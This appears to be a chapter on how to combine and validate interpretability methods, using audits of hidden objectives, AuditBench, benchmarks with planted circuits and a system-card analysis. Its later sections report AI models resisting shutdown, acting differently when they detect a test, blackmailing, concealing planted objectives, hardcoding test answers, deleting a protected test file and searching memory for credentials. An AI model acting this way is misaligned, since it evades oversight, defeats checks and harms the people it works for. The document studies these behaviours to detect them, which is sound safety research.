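If a method gives a positive result 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, one positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The value of a second positive result from a method with the same error rates depends on how often the two methods are wrong together. The last column assumes that the claim had a 20% chance of being true before either result.

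| False positives | Both positive if true | Both positive if false | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 80% |
| Together 10% of the time | 0.64 | 0.10 | 6.4 | 62% |
| The methods always err together | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 50% |

In the last row, the second method adds nothing. The middle row assumes that the methods are still independent when the claim is true.

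Improving one method can strengthen a conclusion as much as adding a second, independent one. If a control reduces a method's false positive rate from 20% to 5%, one positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05 = 16, the same as two independent positive results without the control (0.8/0.2 = 4 for each, and 4 × 4 = 16). A researcher with a limited budget might therefore do better to add random directions as a control in a steering experiment than to train a verbaliser.

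Nobody knows these error rates for most interpretability methods, but researchers can estimate the false positive rates by running both methods on the same null baselines. If each method is wrong on 20 of 100 null cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 4 of the same cases. If both are wrong on 10, the methods have a common weakness.

### What interpretability methods share

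Methods that look different on paper often have a lot in common:

- **Prompts.** If every plural subject in the sentences ends in "s", a probe and a patch from "lamp" to "lamps" can both be picking up the "s".
- **Activations.** Two methods that read the same activation, like the probe and the verbaliser at "door", can respond to the same trace of an earlier word.
- **An SAE.** If its dictionary merges two concepts into one feature, the feature's label, its ablation and steering with its direction all inherit the merger.
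- **The analyst's hypothesis.** Someone who expects to find a "plural subject" feature may choose the sentences, the label and the score to suit that idea. Asking a colleague to analyse the results without knowing the expected answer would help.

Mechanistic Validity, a website with criteria for judging claims about circuits, calls for agreement between methods from different families of evidence, such as an analysis of the weights and an experiment on the activations (*Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity*). Two kinds of ablation don't count as agreement between methods. The criterion also calls for measuring agreement with the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of components that both methods list divided by the number that either lists. If one method lists 10 heads, another lists 12, and 7 are on both lists, the similarity is 7/15, or 0.47. In GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads, random lists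 of those lengths would share about one head, so seven is well above chance.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* describes induction heads as the strongest candidate for a triangulated finding. When a text repeats itself, these heads find the token that followed the current one last time and make the model more likely to predict it next. Researchers have found them by examining attention patterns, analysing weights, ablating heads, and observing them form suddenly during training. An artefact of ablation couldn't explain the evidence from the weights, because weight analysis doesn't run the model on altered activations.

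### How errors build up in a series

Some conclusions need every step of a series to be right. Suppose there is a 90% chance that patching has found the right layer. If it has, there is an 80% chance that the SAE has a suitable feature there, and if it does, a 70% chance that the label is accurate. The chance that all three are right is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504,

or about 50%. A reader who sees three positive results may become more confident with each one, but this conclusion is less certain than any of its steps.

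Multiplying the figures is correct because each one after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. If the three figures were each step's overall chance of being right, the chance that all three steps are right would depend on how the errors overlap, and could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

A later step can also check an earlier one. If steering with the chosen feature switches the verb in new sentences, and steering with random features doesn't, that is good evidence that the feature's direction can control the verb, even if its label is wrong. Yao and colleagues could likewise pick neurons in Pythia-1B with a rough gradient score because their conclusion rested on later replacement tests. The 50% applies to the stronger claim that a "plural subject" feature in this layer controls the verb.

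### Choosing and testing on the same data

Yao and colleagues also ran those tests on new sentences, which helps rule out effects that appeared by chance in the original sample. Suppose a researcher measures the effects of 1,000 features on the verb, and none has any real effect. Because the sample of sentences is limited, the measured effects still vary around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The largest will typically be about 0.32 points, more than three standard deviations from zero. If the researcher tests that feature on the same sentences as if it were the only candidate, it will look highly significant, even though its expected effect on new sentences is zero.

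Choosing a feature, tuning its steering strength, and measuring its effect on the same sentences is what neuroscientists call circular analysis, or double dipping. It exaggerates even real effects, because the largest measured effect is usually partly due to chance. To avoid this, researchers can choose the feature on one set of sentences, tune the steering strength on a second, and measure the effect on a third. The sets should not share nouns or sentence templates.

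A related problem arises when researchers choose each intervention after seeing the results of the last. Ordinary confidence intervals can then be misleading because they assume that the results did not influence the sampling. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* proposes treating such an evaluation as a sequential experiment and using *confidence sequences*, which remain valid when earlier results influence what the researcher tries next and when to stop.

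### A study of invented web elements

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applied several methods to one kind of failure in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step of browsing live websites, the model had to choose from a list of available actions, and the researchers counted any action not on the list as a hallucination. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car-sales site CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinations, many of which referred to plausible page elements such as "Search" or "Find".

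Patching showed that the model's choice of "Search" depended much more on the action list than on the task description. The researchers took cases where the model wrote "Search", added random noise to one part of the prompt, and then restored the original activations one place at a time. The average probability of "Search" was 0.33 with noise in the action list and 0.67 with noise in the task description.

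Restoring the residual stream at layer 27 gave the largest recovery, 0.36. But layer 27 is the model's last layer, and the restored position seems to be the one from which the model predicts the word. Restoring the activation there brings back the output almost by definition, wherever the decision was made, so the result is weak evidence about which layer matters. As Aghzal and colleagues point out, it also doesn't show which property of the list led the model to write "Search".

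Editing the model's components fixed few hallucinations. Aghzal and colleagues tried more than 40 combinations of attention heads and MLPs. The best one tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved that of three MLPs. It fixed 8.9% of hallucinations and broke 2.4% of valid actions. The 8.9% may be too high, because the study reports no separate test cases for the winning combination. The researchers infer that many components share the computation. That is plausible, but the edits were crude. In one example, amplifying a single MLP tenfold produced a string beginning "VA R-1000000000", which looks nothing like the model's natural mistakes.

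A probe did better. The researchers trained it on 1,433 actions and tested it on 356 from other browsing episodes. Using only the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, it had an AUC of 0.80. This means that when a hallucination was paired with a valid action, the probe ranked the hallucination as more suspicious 80% of the time.

Steering used the probe's direction, reversed to point towards valid actions. At the best position, layer and strength, it fixed 85.4% of hallucinations and broke 7.0% of valid actions. At twice that strength, it fixed none and broke 96.9% of valid actions. The 85.4% figure is consistent with 35 successes in 41 cases, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 93%. The study reports no comparison with random directions of the same length.

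The steering direction came from the probe, so the two results aren't independent. When the researchers changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and steering fixed only 58.1% of hallucinations. The direction evidently encoded something about the format, which made both methods less effective. Steering still added evidence that this direction affects the output.

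The SAE gave no clear explanation. The ten features that differed most between hallucinations and valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained on ordinary text may lack the concepts an agent uses. They may also have looked in the wrong layer. They chose layer 27 because patching had its largest effect there, but if that effect was a consequence of restoring the last layer, it wasn't a good reason to choose layer 27. Steering worked best at layers 17 and 18, where they didn't report trying an SAE, so we can't tell which explanation is correct.

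Together, the results show that the model's activations can predict an invented action before the model writes it, and that changing the activations along one direction can prevent many of these errors when the action list has its original format. They also show that the list influences which action the model chooses. They don't identify the mechanism, and Aghzal and colleagues don't claim they do.

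### When methods disagree

Suppose two independent methods have the error rates used earlier, and one gives a positive result while the other gives a negative one. The positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the negative result has a ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. Their product is 1, so the claim is as likely as it was before the two results.

Agreement between methods strengthens a conclusion only if both methods test the same claim, and probes and interventions usually don't. In the web study, probes could detect hallucinations well as early as the first layer at the position where the model starts naming the page element, but steering at that position worked poorly, fixing at most 46% of them.

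When a probe can read a property but changing the activations has no effect, several explanations remain open:

| Possible explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't use the information | Other kinds of ablation, and a case where the intervention is known to work |
| Another route supplies the same information | Ablating several components together |
| The intervention left some of the information in place | Training a new probe on the altered activations |
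| The probe reads something that merely goes along with the property | A dataset in which the two come apart |

The web study has an example of the second explanation. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same page element before, so it could still recover the element from its record of past actions when noise hid the action list.

Tests of circuits can disagree too. If ablating a circuit removes a behaviour but the circuit can't produce that behaviour alone, Mechanistic Validity's *G — How to Handle Instrument Disagreement* treats the circuit as incomplete. The missing parts may be components that handle unusual cases or make the computation more robust, which Barez and colleagues say can lie outside the main circuit. A component that is sufficient but also affects many other tasks is probably a hub they share.

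Sometimes the disagreement is about a component's label. Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* describes a hypothetical attention head whose weights look suited to copying names. Ablating it hurts performance on the indirect object task, but swapping the part of its activation that should represent the name doesn't change the output as expected. Researchers should explain this failure or drop the label "name mover". Reporting only the two favourable results would make the evidence look more consistent than it is.

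### Grading the evidence

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* turns a set of results into one of five grades. It draws on medicine's GRADE system, which rates evidence from high to very low. The table applies a shortened version to the claim that a group of attention heads carries the subject's number to the verb.

| Grade | What the evidence would have to show |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim and a measurement, such as a probe's accuracy |
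| Causally suggestive | Ablating the heads hurts agreement more than ablating as many random ones |
| Mechanistically supported | The heads reproduce agreement alone, other tasks suffer much less, and the result repeats |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions find overlapping heads, and the result extends to new text or another model size |
| Validated | Every head's role is known, a new numerical prediction has come true, and researchers have tested where the account stops working |

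Two further verdicts are "disconfirmed", for claims that the evidence contradicts, and "underdetermined", for claims that the evidence can't distinguish from a rival. A claim also loses the "triangulated" grade if the methods supporting it turn out to share a hidden assumption.

The weakest kind of evidence limits the grade, so a strong result in one area can't make up for a missing test in another. This rule is sensible when the conclusion needs every part to hold, but it can be harsh. Without a random control, a claim about the direction steered in the web study would be graded "proposed", the same as a claim based on a probe result alone, although the steering result is clearly better evidence. The grade is most useful for identifying the next experiment, which here is steering with random directions.

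Researchers shouldn't treat these grades as an established standard. The website names no author or institution, and its pages are inconsistent. The *Verdicts* page ranks "triangulated" above "mechanistically supported", while Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* reverses that order. *The Five Validity Types* also states that no published paper has reached "validated", but the *Verdicts* page gives that grade to a 2023 account of a small network that learned modular addition. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes another scale, from A to E, and asks researchers to compare different ways of calculating the grade. Until they have done so, a paper that reports a grade should also list the evidence behind it.

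### Starting with the simplest method

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the task and trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and adding complexity only when those fail. Under its standards, researchers who contribute a method must compare it with simpler ones on a concrete task. For those who contribute an explanation, beating other methods matters less than making a non-trivial prediction that turns out to be true.

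One of their examples is a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This supported the hypothesis that the model had been confused, and the researchers didn't have to look inside the model to test it.

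Another example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour at first because the model often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, emphasises that the direction came from a single pair of prompts and that more complex methods hadn't done better. But Nanda and colleagues also report that several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't make it blackmail anyone, one of the misaligned behaviours at issue. Checking only whether the model still mentioned a test, the simplest measure of success, would not have distinguished these directions from ones that also changed its behaviour.

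*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports judging methods by such tasks but warns that the more researchers optimise for a substitute task, the further it may drift from the real goal. Nanda and colleagues raise the same risk themselves, with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit plans to lie. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, wants researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. Researchers don't always have to choose, because a task can test understanding. In one example from Nanda and colleagues, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others, who don't know the goal, try to find it.

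The web study shows why the purpose matters. A few lines of code could catch every hallucination by comparing each action with the list, since an action missing from the list is a hallucination by definition. The probe can't detect hallucinations more accurately than that, although it gives a warning slightly earlier. The internal methods are worth using only if they help explain the error, so the researchers should judge them by the predictions they lead to. For instance, if the model follows a general habit of searching, changing the page so that searching is pointless should make invented search boxes less common.

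Nanda and colleagues think rigour comes partly from carefully combining evidence from several sources. Their argument is about what justifies adding a method, while the grades describe how far a claim has been tested. A simple steering vector can outperform other methods on a task without showing how the model works, and a well-supported circuit may not help with that task.

### What a combination needs

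A paper that combines methods should give readers three things beyond the tests for each single method.

1. **A reason for each part.** The authors should name the error that the part could reveal or the question that the earlier parts left open. For the lamps, patching can show whether the information that a probe reads affects the verb. A verbaliser on the same activation needs a better reason than providing another positive result. An SAE may have one if it suggested a hypothesis that nobody had thought of.
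2. **Separate data.** The authors should say which examples they used to choose layers, features and strengths, and which they kept for the final test. In a series, they should also say which choices came from earlier results, as the choice of SAE layer did in the web study.
3. **Results with each part removed.** In a parallel study, the authors can leave out one method at a time and see whether the conclusion still stands. Suppose a probe, a verbaliser and patching each give a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 4, the verbaliser always errs with the probe, and patching errs independently. The combined ratio is 16. It stays at 16 without the verbaliser but falls to 4 without patching.

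Researchers have to replace a step in a series with something simpler, because removing it would leave the next step with nothing to test. If an SAE supplied the direction for steering, they can repeat the experiment with random features and with the difference between the average activations for plural and singular subjects. If the difference in averages changes just as many verbs with no more damage to the text, the SAE hasn't improved control of the verb. These replacements are more informative in a model with a planted answer, where researchers can also check whether each version finds the right mechanism.

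## Testing a whole pipeline against a known answer

A researcher who plants a behaviour in a model knows what a correct analysis should find. Suppose she trains a copy of a language model to write "is" after plural subjects whenever the text mentions a lighthouse, and gives the copy to colleagues without telling them about the rule. If their pipeline leads them to the rule, it worked on this model, even though nobody can check every feature label and patching score.

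Repeating the exercise gives error rates for the whole pipeline, provided some of the models have nothing planted in them. If the colleagues find the planted behaviour in 8 of 10 altered models and report a similar one in 2 of 10 unaltered models, a positive report has a likelihood ratio of 4. That figure applies only to models like the ones in the test.

### A blind audit of a hidden objective

The best-known test of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained a model on documents describing flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The resulting model did whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models, including things the second stage had never rewarded.

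Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. The successful teams used SAEs, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data.

This result shows that auditors can find a concealed objective, but not how much the SAEs contributed. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the lack of either could explain the difference. Four teams is also a very small sample. If one team was going to fail regardless of its access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

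### AuditBench

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used AI agents as auditors, because the agents can start afresh each time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents many more models to audit.

AuditBench has 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 planted behaviours, two ways of planting them, and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. The milder training against confessing has the model imitate evasive answers,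 and the stronger version, called KTO, also penalises confessions.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a judge model decided that any of them described the planted behaviour. The table shows how often the auditor succeeded over 16 runs on each target model.

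| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Without the helper, which writes up to 100 prompts at a time and collects the answers, they were no better than chat alone.

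Tools that use the model's internals helped in only one of the four training conditions. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder concealment training, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with such a tool. On models with the stronger concealment training, these tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

Even the 46.9% may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 28 models with milder concealment training, and the results include those models. Their main success story for SAEs comes from one of the 12, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and in 1 of 16 without it. (An activation oracle did better still, with 14 of 16.)

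### Good tools in an agent's hands

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent. In one test, a model made ten guesses from the tool's output alone. In another, a judge who already knew the planted behaviour decided whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well in these tests didn't help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. They give three reasons:

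- **The agent hardly uses the tool.** In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.
- **The tool distracts the agent.** Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.
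- **The agent can't turn the evidence into the right hypothesis.** One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

The last reason also points to a weakness in the second standalone test. A judge who knows about the hardcoding can easily see why a feature for input formats matters, but an auditor must first think of hardcoding. Judging an SAE by whether its features "relate to" a known behaviour will therefore overestimate its value in an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may be smaller with a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5.

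### Circuits built in by training

An audit can show that a pipeline found a behaviour, but not that it correctly described the mechanism. To check the description, researchers need a model whose mechanism they already know. They can compile a program into a transformer's weights, but most of the weights are then zero, which makes the result very unlike a trained model.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained 86 small transformers to follow circuits chosen in advance. For the lamps, such a circuit might say that one particular head carries the subject's number to the verb. The training rewards the model for three things:

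- It chooses the right verb.
- Swapping that head's activation between "lamp" and "lamps" changes the verb as the circuit predicts.
- Swapping any other head's activation changes nothing.

An earlier training method lacked the third condition, and components outside the intended circuit ended up affecting the output.

Gupta and colleagues then compared five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses training to find which parts of the model can be left out. Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. ACDC's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of a version of edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates effects from gradients.

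This ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the models. They found unusually small gradients, perhaps because they had trained the models to a perfect score, and this would make some gradient-based methods perform worse. The known answer also depends on the kind of ablation. When they set activations to zero, some components outside the circuit also affected the output.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared more methods on four ordinary language models and one small model with a built-in circuit for the indirect object task. For the small model, the score is the probability that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. The ordinary models have no known circuit, so their score is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 across circuits of many sizes. The table shows results for the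 indirect object task.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution with integrated gradients, on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same, on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

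Patching every connection gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small but recovered the known circuit less well than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave this slow method too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects. The second and third methods tied on the known circuit, although their faithfulness differed greatly. With only one known circuit, we can't tell whether the wrong circuits tend to score higher on faithfulness or the small model with the known circuit is unusual.

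The benchmark's other track tests methods for finding the features that represent a step in a hypothesised algorithm, such as carrying the one in addition. Distributed alignment search did best, while SAE features were no better than single neurons. This track has no planted answer either, because the algorithm is the researchers' guess. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods brought large improvements on this track in a competition using the same benchmark. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can fit almost any algorithm, so these gains need checking on networks with random weights.

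### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and then given the milder concealment training, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger kind. Both groups had the same planted behaviours, so the way researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easy it is to find. Nobody knows which of these models, if any, resembles one that developed an unwanted behaviour during ordinary training.

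Planted behaviours may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Julian Minder and colleagues, which found that training on a narrow set of data leaves clear traces in a model's activations. A habit that develops gradually from many kinds of data may be more spread out. But the model may not have been trained to conceal that habit, which would make it easier to find by talking to the model.

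Planting can also add behavior that the researchers didn't intend. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 audit transcripts, they found that in about a fifth of them the model had carried on past the end of its own answer and invented a reply from the user. Almost all of these models had the stronger concealment training. This happened because about 11% of the training pairs mistakenly had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Under the original answer key, an auditor who correctly reported the invented messages would have been scored as wrong.

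Gupta and colleagues regard their small models as an easy test, and infer that a method that fails on them will fail on large models too. This is reasonable if the planted version is easier in every way, but the small gradients show that it can be harder in some ways. A failure is evidence against a method only if the researcher can rule out such artefacts.

Developers have also tested the audits they use in practice. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but didn't train them to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. With so few models tested, these results are still consistent with an audit that misses up to 63% of such saboteurs and falsely flags up to 78% of harmless models (each at 95% confidence, by the formula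 used for case studies). The test also doesn't measure how well the audit would detect a model that hides its sabotage.

### Can known answers replace other controls?

Some researchers doubt that benchmarks can make up for weak experimental methods in interpretability. In most of machine learning, researchers can work fast and rely on rough statistics because they can soon detect a bad idea from its score on a public test. Interpretability has no such score for whether someone has understood a network. The doubters cite a study that applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor. The methods gave plausible results but did not reveal how the chip works, although engineers know its design completely. On this view, researchers have to ask how they might be fooling themselves about each result, and design a test that would reveal the mistake.

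One of InterpBench's creators replied by asking why the field doesn't require tests on models with known answers, similar to the test in the microprocessor study. Researchers would then only have to worry about whether the test model is realistic enough, instead of every possible source of error.

The reply was that researchers can't be sure a realistically trained model learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training and the algorithm may be unrealistic. Both sides think tests with known answers are valuable and disagree only about how far a good score can replace other controls.

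The dilemma is a serious problem for circuits, and we would expect it to produce conflicting rankings like those in MIB. It matters less for behaviours, because researchers can confirm that a model flatters its users without knowing how it does so. But a pipeline's average score is weak evidence that a particular finding is correct. An auditor who is right about half of the models in AuditBench needs further evidence to know whether a finding about a new model is correct.

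### A system card, where nobody knows the answer

Developers mostly use these pipelines on models for which the correct answer is unknown. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) devotes about 30 pages to the model's internals. The analysis combines SAE features, probes, steering, directions for emotions and personality traits, and a verbaliser trained from an earlier version of the same model. The table gives four of the main findings.

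| Finding | Evidence | Control | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for calm, positive emotions make destructive actions more likely | Steering, and the same directions in unsteered transcripts | Similar transcripts in which the model stopped to think | An earlier version of the model |
| The model sometimes suspects a test without saying so | Verbaliser and probe | 465 ordinary coding transcripts | The two methods correlate only weakly |
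| Suppressing this suspicion makes some misbehaviour more common | Steering with three directions | Directions from unrelated pairs of sentences | Little effect on deception or power-seeking |
| The model silently reasons about how a grader will score it | Verbaliser, with some related SAE features | None | No test of whether this affects the output |

The first finding has the best support. Anthropic tried many directions, so some could have seemed to work by chance. But the directions that increased destructive actions when added were also more active before such actions in unsteered transcripts. The two tests could have disagreed even though they used the same directions.

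The second finding is less secure. After removing transcripts that openly mentioned evaluation, Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. These are probably the figures behind the 8 to 17% that Astral Codex Ten attributes to a probe, but they come mostly from the verbaliser. In the ordinary coding transcripts, the rate was 0.3% (seven of about 2,700 turns).

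That is a large difference, but the two sets of transcripts also differ in topic. The tests involve suicidal users, weapons-grade uranium and threats to shut the model down, and a verbaliser might associate such topics with safety tests even if the model doesn't believe it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in serious situations. Real conversations on the same topics would be a better control.

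Anthropic has more confidence in transcripts that both the probe and the verbaliser flagged, and it presents four of them. But if the probe flags the top 5% of turns and the verbaliser flags about 7.6%, both will flag roughly 4 turns in every 1,000 by chance alone. Anthropic would need to show that the actual overlap exceeds this rate to use it as evidence. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related worry about a later card, that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions.

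The methods disagreed in one of the cases about graders. The model deleted a test file that it had been told not to modify. The verbaliser mentioned grading at about 10% of the tokens, but no SAE feature for grading was active. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser and suspects that the SAE is too small to have learned such a feature. That may be right, but the prompt told the model that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so a verbaliser that only reconstructed the prompt could also have mentioned grading.

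Anthropic itself acknowledges several of these limits, warning that the verbaliser can invent details and that results from early versions may not hold for the final model. When the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials, Anthropic found no clear evidence from the SAE or the verbaliser that the model knew this was wrong, although both indicated awareness that the search might be unsafe or cross a boundary. Anthropic is less cautious in the summary in its later card for Mythos 5 (June 2026), where it writes that its analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive".

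Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* also concedes that there is no direct way to check whether a verbaliser's description is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation really encodes. Planting a belief in a model would allow such a check. Researchers could train one copy of the model on documents saying that messages from a certain fictional company are always tests, and another on documents saying that they come from real customers. They would then give both copies the same messages and ask someone who hasn't been told which copy is which to work it out from the verbaliser's descriptions. Because both copies receive the same messages, reconstructing the messages from the descriptions would not help that person identify the copies.

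## What the negative results on sparse autoencoders show

Researchers have no known answer to check an SAE's features against in an ordinary language model, but they can test whether the features help with a task they know how to score. Two groups did this in 2025, hoping that SAEs would outperform simpler methods, and both found that the simpler methods did at least as well. How far such a result generalizes depends on the SAE, the task, and the methods the SAE was compared with.

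### Detecting harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs and released a large public set, Gemma Scope. In a 2025 update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report testing whether SAEs help detect harmful requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. They expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to rely on concepts such as danger or violence, and so to be less likely than an ordinary linear probe to learn coincidences in the training data.

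The harmful training requests came from the HarmBench collection and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's safety training. They also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The shifted test set used different collections, jailbreaks and harmless instructions, such as repeating the text in capital letters. The training set had 4,046 examples and the shifted set had 3,850. The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

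The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the shifted set. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, and they worked on new examples from the same sources, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted set, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The team tested two explanations. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on ordinary text, so they might have lacked concepts that matter in conversations. Training them further on chats closed only about half the gap, and training new ones on chats alone did no better. The SAEs might also have been discarding information, so the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe's AUC was lower than that of a probe on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar data and 0.048 on the shifted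 set, so the reconstruction had lost information that mattered mostly when the data changed.

There are other possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail this test. Another possibility is that the SAEs learned the right concepts badly, or represented the coincidences as clearly as the real signal.

Two aspects of the design also worked against SAEs. The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, so the test could show that SAEs were worse but not that they were much better. SAEs had also helped the linear probe beforehand, by exposing unintended differences in the data. While inspecting SAE features, the team noticed that one for question marks separated the two collections well, because only Alpaca contained questions. They removed such differences and acknowledge that the linear probe would otherwise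 probably have learned them.

The result therefore rules out both an advantage for these SAEs on this task and missing chat data as the whole explanation. It doesn't show how SAEs would compare on a task where linear probes do poorly.

The team decided to reduce its research on SAEs, but Smith and colleagues say that their own result wouldn't have been enough to justify this. They also cite other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. If SAEs were a big step forward, they argue, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. This argument is a sensible basis for deciding what to work on next, but it is weaker evidence about what SAEs can do, since it depends on which tasks people happened to try. The team kept SAEs as a tool and said it might return to researching them if their main problems became more tractable.

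### A hundred and thirteen datasets

A single task may happen to suit linear probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose activations differed most between the two answers. The comparison classifiers were of five standard kinds, including logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) and small neural networks, and were trained on the original activations.

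One study tested whether SAE probes add anything for someone who already has the standard methods. For each dataset, the researchers picked the standard method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the candidates. If SAE probes add something, the second test AUC should be higher on average.

Choosing on the test data instead would be a form of double dipping, because an SAE probe no better than the standard methods would still win on some datasets by luck, which would raise the average. In a forum post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels say they were at first excited by gains of this kind on noisy datasets.

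With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then tried four conditions in which they thought SAEs should have an edge:

- **Few examples.** They varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples.
- **Unbalanced classes.** Between 5% and 95% of the examples were positive.
- **Wrong labels.** They flipped up to half of the training labels.
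- **Shifted data.** On eight datasets, they changed the test examples, for instance by translating them.

SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these conditions. For wrong labels and shifted data, the comparison was directly between an SAE probe and logistic regression, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data.

In one failure under shifted data, a feature that detected mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it did not respond at all to the French phrase for "living room". Labeling the feature "mentions of living rooms" would have hidden its dependence on language.

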